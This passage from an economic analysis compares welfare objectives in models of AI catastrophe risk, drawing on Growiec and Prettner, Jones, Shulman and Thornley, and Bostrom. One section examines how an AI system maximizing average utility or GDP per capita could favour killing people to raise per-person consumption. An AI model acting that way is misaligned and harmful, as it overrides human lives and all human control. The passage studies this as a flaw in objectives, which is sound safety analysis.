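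In a fully automated economy, total consumption and the score then stay the same whether 1 percent or 99 percent of people die. In an economy that still needs workers, when half the people in the 100-person example die, output falls by 37 percent, so the score falls too. But with γ at 1.5 and the very low consumption level at which Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero, the score falls by only 0.12 percent at first.

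The total objective also depends on whether utility is calculated from total consumption or consumption per person. If it uses total consumption, doubling the number of people who share the same output doubles welfare, so a planner would want to add people without limit. If it uses consumption per person and utility is logarithmic, the planner would stop adding people when each person consumed about 2.7 times the subsistence minimum.

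The paper's numbers fit consumption per person better than total consumption. Initial consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence looks like one person's yearly spending in dollars, and the discussion of the results refers to "per capita consumption". The choice between the two readings doesn't affect any of the published risk limits, because population follows the same path with and without AI until everyone dies. For a partial loss in an automated economy, it determines whether average welfare stays the same or rises.

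Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI system with the average objective would favor a small population. This holds only if the objective also uses consumption per person. If the system maximized the utility of total consumption, its objective would not depend on the number of people.

### AI systems that maximize average utility

The planner in a growth model usually takes population as given and chooses how much to consume and save. An AI system that ran the economy might be able to choose the population as well. Growiec and Prettner expect the standard objectives, total and average welfare, to lead to "vastly different outcomes" once a system can redistribute consumption freely and control how many people there are. A system maximizing total welfare would create as many people as possible with lives barely worth living, while one maximizing average welfare would keep the population small,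 even by killing people.

The population and consumption per person that an AI system would choose depend on the number exponent, ν. Suppose the system controls a fully automated economy whose output would give each person alive today $40,000 a year. It divides this output equally and chooses the number of people, N, to maximize N^ν·u(c), where c is consumption per person. An additional person raises the score as long as ν·v(c) is above 1, so the system chooses the consumption level at which v(c) equals 1/ν. The table uses Jones's figures for the value of life.

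| Number exponent ν | Population relative to today, log utility | Consumption per person | Population relative to today, γ = 2 | Consumption per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 times | $270 | 3.5 times | $11,400 |
| 0.5 | 55 times | $730 | 2.3 times | $17,100 |
| 0.17 | the same | $40,000 | the same | $40,000 |
| 0.1 | 2% | $2.2 million | 64% | $63,000 |
| 0 | as few as possible | no upper limit | as few as possible | no upper limit |

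In every row except the last, the chosen level of consumption per person stays the same when output grows. If the economy doubled, the system would double the population, and no one would be richer. The table leaves out the time and cost of raising children, so it shows what the system would aim for, not what it could achieve in a few years.

The average objective also gives the system a reason to prefer killing to birth control, because killing is faster. Suppose births stopped and people continued to die at 1 percent a year. The population would halve in 69 years, and in a fully automated economy consumption per person would gradually double relative to its old path. With log utility and a discount rate of 2 percent, this slow decline adds about 19 units of discounted utility per person. Killing half the population at once adds about 35, because the survivors have the higher consumption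 from the start. Speed would matter much less with a discount rate close to zero.

Caring only about the worst-off person does not solve the problem. Growiec and Prettner include this as the Rawlsian objective, after the philosopher John Rawls, and point out that it would lead an AI system to redistribute consumption until everyone had the same amount. The worst-off person's consumption would then equal average consumption, which in an automated economy rises whenever somebody dies.

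Developers could give a system such a goal by accident. In explaining why AI alignment is hard, Growiec and Prettner mention GDP per capita as one of societies' imperfect proxies for long-run flourishing. A government trying to raise GDP per capita is constrained by laws, elections and the conscience of its officials, and would not consider doing so by reducing the population. An AI system whose only goal was to raise GDP per capita would not have these constraints.

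In Growiec and Prettner's most hopeful scenario, "cornucopia", an AI system with well-aligned goals maximizes long-run human utility. The formula for its goal is the one they later call the average objective, except that it omits the risk of extinction. If C is consumption per person, the aligned system has the same goal they warn about. The scenario is benign because population in the model follows a fixed path. An AI system that could change population would need either a different objective or a rule against killing people.

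### Models that price each person's risk

Some work on AI risk values deaths through each person's own risk of dying, which gives a definite answer for partial losses. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The objective belongs to one self-interested person who represents everybody:

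u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·βV.

Here x is spending on safety, δ(x) is the remaining risk of death, and βV is the discounted utility of the rest of that person's life. The formula has no population term, but unlike the average objective, it counts the person's possible death as a loss.

At the usual $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, this is roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year, ignoring how well the spending works. In Jones's baseline case, spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent.

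This calculation also applies to catastrophes that kill only part of the population. Any catastrophe with the same expected share of deaths as a 1 percent chance of extinction justifies spending 15.8 percent of GDP, and a 1 percent chance of losing half the population justifies 8.3 percent. Under the average objective, the right amount to spend on any partial loss would be zero if survivors' consumption were unchanged.

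Jones takes the idea from a partial loss, the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 0.3 percent of Americans. The country gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid infection. Jones does not think that 4 percent was the ideal amount. An earlier study by Hall, Jones and Klenow found that society would have been willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44 percent of people. Under the average objective, the lost output would have been a cost and the deaths would have had no weight, so precautions would have been justified only if they also protected output.

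The baseline model gives no weight to future generations. Jones shows how to include them by adding a term for their welfare to V. Partial loss and extinction are then no longer equivalent, because extinction removes the whole term, while the death of half the population removes at most about half of it, and much less if the population recovers.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so their definition includes partial loss of the population. As in standard cost-benefit analysis, their objective is the sum of what citizens would pay to reduce their own risk of death. With a world population of just under 9 billion, the smallest such catastrophe gives each person a 5/9 chance of dying.

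They estimate that a set of policies costing less than $400 billion would reduce the risk of catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 percent for ten years, it is $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80 percent of this benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

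If every catastrophe killed all 9 billion people, the same reduction in risk would save 330,000 American lives and be worth 1.8 times as much. The method gives each of the last 4 billion deaths the same weight as each of the first 5 billion, and adds nothing for the end of the species. Shulman and Thornley address that separately, by proposing that governments also fund things that mainly benefit later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, to the extent that people alive today are willing to pay for them.

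Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, examine the probability that an existential catastrophe ever happens. They argue that faster technological progress often lowers this probability, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage and because richer people give up more consumption for safety. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the risk-minimizing rate of technological growth is typically positive and may be high. This measure does not count the death of half of humanity if civilization recovers fully, whichever welfare objective one prefers.

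Their first reason also applies to partial losses, since less time at a dangerous stage means fewer chances for any kind of disaster. The argument about wealth depends on the planner's objective. If a catastrophe would kill many people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged, a planner who maximizes average welfare would give up nothing to prevent it, however rich the world became.

One can adapt such models, which use a yearly risk of extinction m, to catastrophes that each kill a fraction ψ. If survivors' consumption is unaffected and the losses are permanent, the planner should replace m with

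[1 − (1 − ψ)^ν] · m.

With a 1 percent yearly risk of losing half the population, the planner adds 0.5 percentage points to the discount rate under the total objective, 0.29 points when ν is one half, and nothing under the average objective. This could reverse one of Growiec and Prettner's strongest conclusions. In their preferred case, if the risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never build advanced AI. If each catastrophe killed only half the population, a planner with the average objective would always build it, at least until repeated losses threatened the survival of the species. Twenty-three such catastrophes would reduce a population of 8 billion to fewer than 1,000.

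### Doubling consumption at the risk of mass death

To compare the objectives directly, take a simpler example in which AI permanently doubles everyone's consumption but, with probability p, also kills a randomly chosen fraction ψ of the population. The survivors still get the doubled consumption. Utility is 6 today, as in the example with 100 people.

Under log utility, doubling consumption raises each person's utility to 6.69. A planner with the total objective accepts AI if

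(1 − pψ) × 6.69 ≥ 6,

so the expected share of people killed, pψ, must not exceed about 10 percent. When γ is 2, utility rises only to 6.5 and the limit is 7.7 percent. A planner with the average objective accepts every value of p as long as ψ is below 1, because utility per survivor rises whether or not the catastrophe happens.

The table gives the highest acceptable value of p under log utility.

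| Share killed ψ | Total objective | ν = 0.5 | ν = 0.1 | Average objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 21% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 12% | 15% | 50% | 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 12% | 28% | 100% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row everyone dies and all the objectives agree. Jones studies this case, as do Growiec and Prettner. A modeller who looked only at that row would conclude that the number exponent is unimportant. The last column shows the average objective's jump at extinction, from 100 to 10 percent.

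The row for a loss of 10 percent shows an uncomfortable implication of the total objective. A planner with this objective would accept the certain deaths of 10 percent of humanity, about 800 million people, in return for doubling everyone else's consumption. If people did not know who would die, each would be close to indifferent to this trade, so the result also follows from their own expected utility. Those who object probably think that gains in income should not be traded for other people's deaths at this rate, or perhaps at any rate.

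The limit depends on how much people value being alive compared with consuming more. The value of 6 is for Americans. At Adhami and colleagues' average of 2.7 across 101 countries, a planner with the total objective would accept the deaths of 20 percent of people for the doubling. With Growiec and Prettner's zero of utility and γ at 1.5, the limit is 0.14 percent. The capital that survivors inherit has little effect on the limit. Even if each death freed all of a person's consumption, as in a fully automated economy, the American limit under log utility would rise only from 10 to 12 percent.

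If a catastrophe made survivors poorer, the average objective would also limit the acceptable probability of catastrophe. Suppose survivors' consumption fell to half of today's level instead of doubling. Their utility would be 5.31, and a planner with the average objective would accept AI only if the probability of catastrophe was at most 50 percent. That limit would be the same whether the catastrophe killed one person in ten or nine in ten, while under the total objective it would fall from 36 percent to 11 percent.

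### Lives that AI medicine would save

An objective that leaves out deaths in a catastrophe must also leave out the lives that AI saves. This matters because Jones's planner accepts the largest risks when AI improves medicine.

Jones's richer model uses the total objective, and its population grows at the birth rate b minus the death rate m. AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. If AI also halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, average life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years. The table's last column applies the average objective with the same 2 percent effective discount rate that Jones uses for a world without AI.

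| γ | Highest acceptable risk of extinction, total objective, death rate unchanged | Total objective, death rate halved | Average objective, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 35% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 1.9% |

Jones explains that longer lives and the risk of extinction are "in the same units", so longer lives, unlike extra consumption, do not run into diminishing marginal utility. Under the total objective, a lower death rate means that more people are alive at every later date, which can make up for a considerable risk of extinction. Under the average objective, the number of people alive does not affect welfare, so the lower death rate adds nothing.

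The two objectives differ most when the planner is patient. Suppose that AI makes consumption infinite immediately and γ is 2. If the discount rate in Jones's model is low enough that ρ − b is slightly negative, a planner who maximizes total welfare accepts a 91 percent risk of extinction when AI also halves the death rate, and 3 percent when it does not. A planner who maximizes average welfare, with the same effective discount rate as in the case without medical progress, accepts 3 percent either way.

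In the model, longer lives raise population growth because the birth rate stays the same. Jones uses an example to show that tolerance for extinction risk can be high under the total objective even without this faster growth. In the example, the same number of people are born each year and all live for a fixed number of years. Without discounting, doubling the length of life doubles the long-run population, and a planner with the total objective would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to achieve this.

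The result also does not require giving any value to births, because Jones's formula depends only on the difference ρ − b. A planner who ignores future births and discounts at 1 percent would get the same limits as one who counts them, assumes a birth rate of 1 percent and discounts at 2 percent. Somebody who is neutral about births can therefore accept the 29 percent figure, but somebody who uses the average objective cannot.

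Rejecting a safe medical breakthrough could even score higher on the average objective if the capital stock is fixed. Suppose that longer lives double the population of a fully automated economy from 100 to 200 people and output stays the same. Consumption per person halves, so average utility falls from 6 to 5.31, while total utility rises from 600 to 1,061. This reverses the example of the 50 deaths and depends on the same assumption that people add nothing to output.

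Growiec and Prettner treat Jones's medical case as equivalent to a fall in the background risk of extinction from causes such as pandemics and nuclear war. Either change lowers the effective discount rate in the total objective. The two are not equivalent under the average objective, because a lower risk of extinction raises expected welfare but a lower individual death rate does not. The possible reduction in extinction risk is also smaller. By their estimates, the background risk is probably no more than about 1 in 3,000 a year even with nuclear and biological weapons, while Jones's medicine lowers each person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 200.

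Longer lives also explain why Bostrom's limit on the risk of extinction is as high as 97 percent. Bostrom's objective is existing people's own life expectancy, adjusted for quality in some versions, and a successful launch of superintelligence would raise that expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years. A planner with the average objective would accept no risk of extinction to make life longer but no better from year to year. If superintelligence also doubled the quality of each year, this planner would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

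Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100 percent, because it might not kill everyone. The limit also depends on what happens to the survivors. Suppose a misaligned system would kill half of humanity. If the survivors still received the medicine, the average person could expect 700 more years of life even if misalignment were certain, so any probability of it would be acceptable. If the survivors had only their original 40 years left, the limit would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. In this example, about half of the increase from 97.1 to 100 percent therefore depends on the survivors receiving the medicine.
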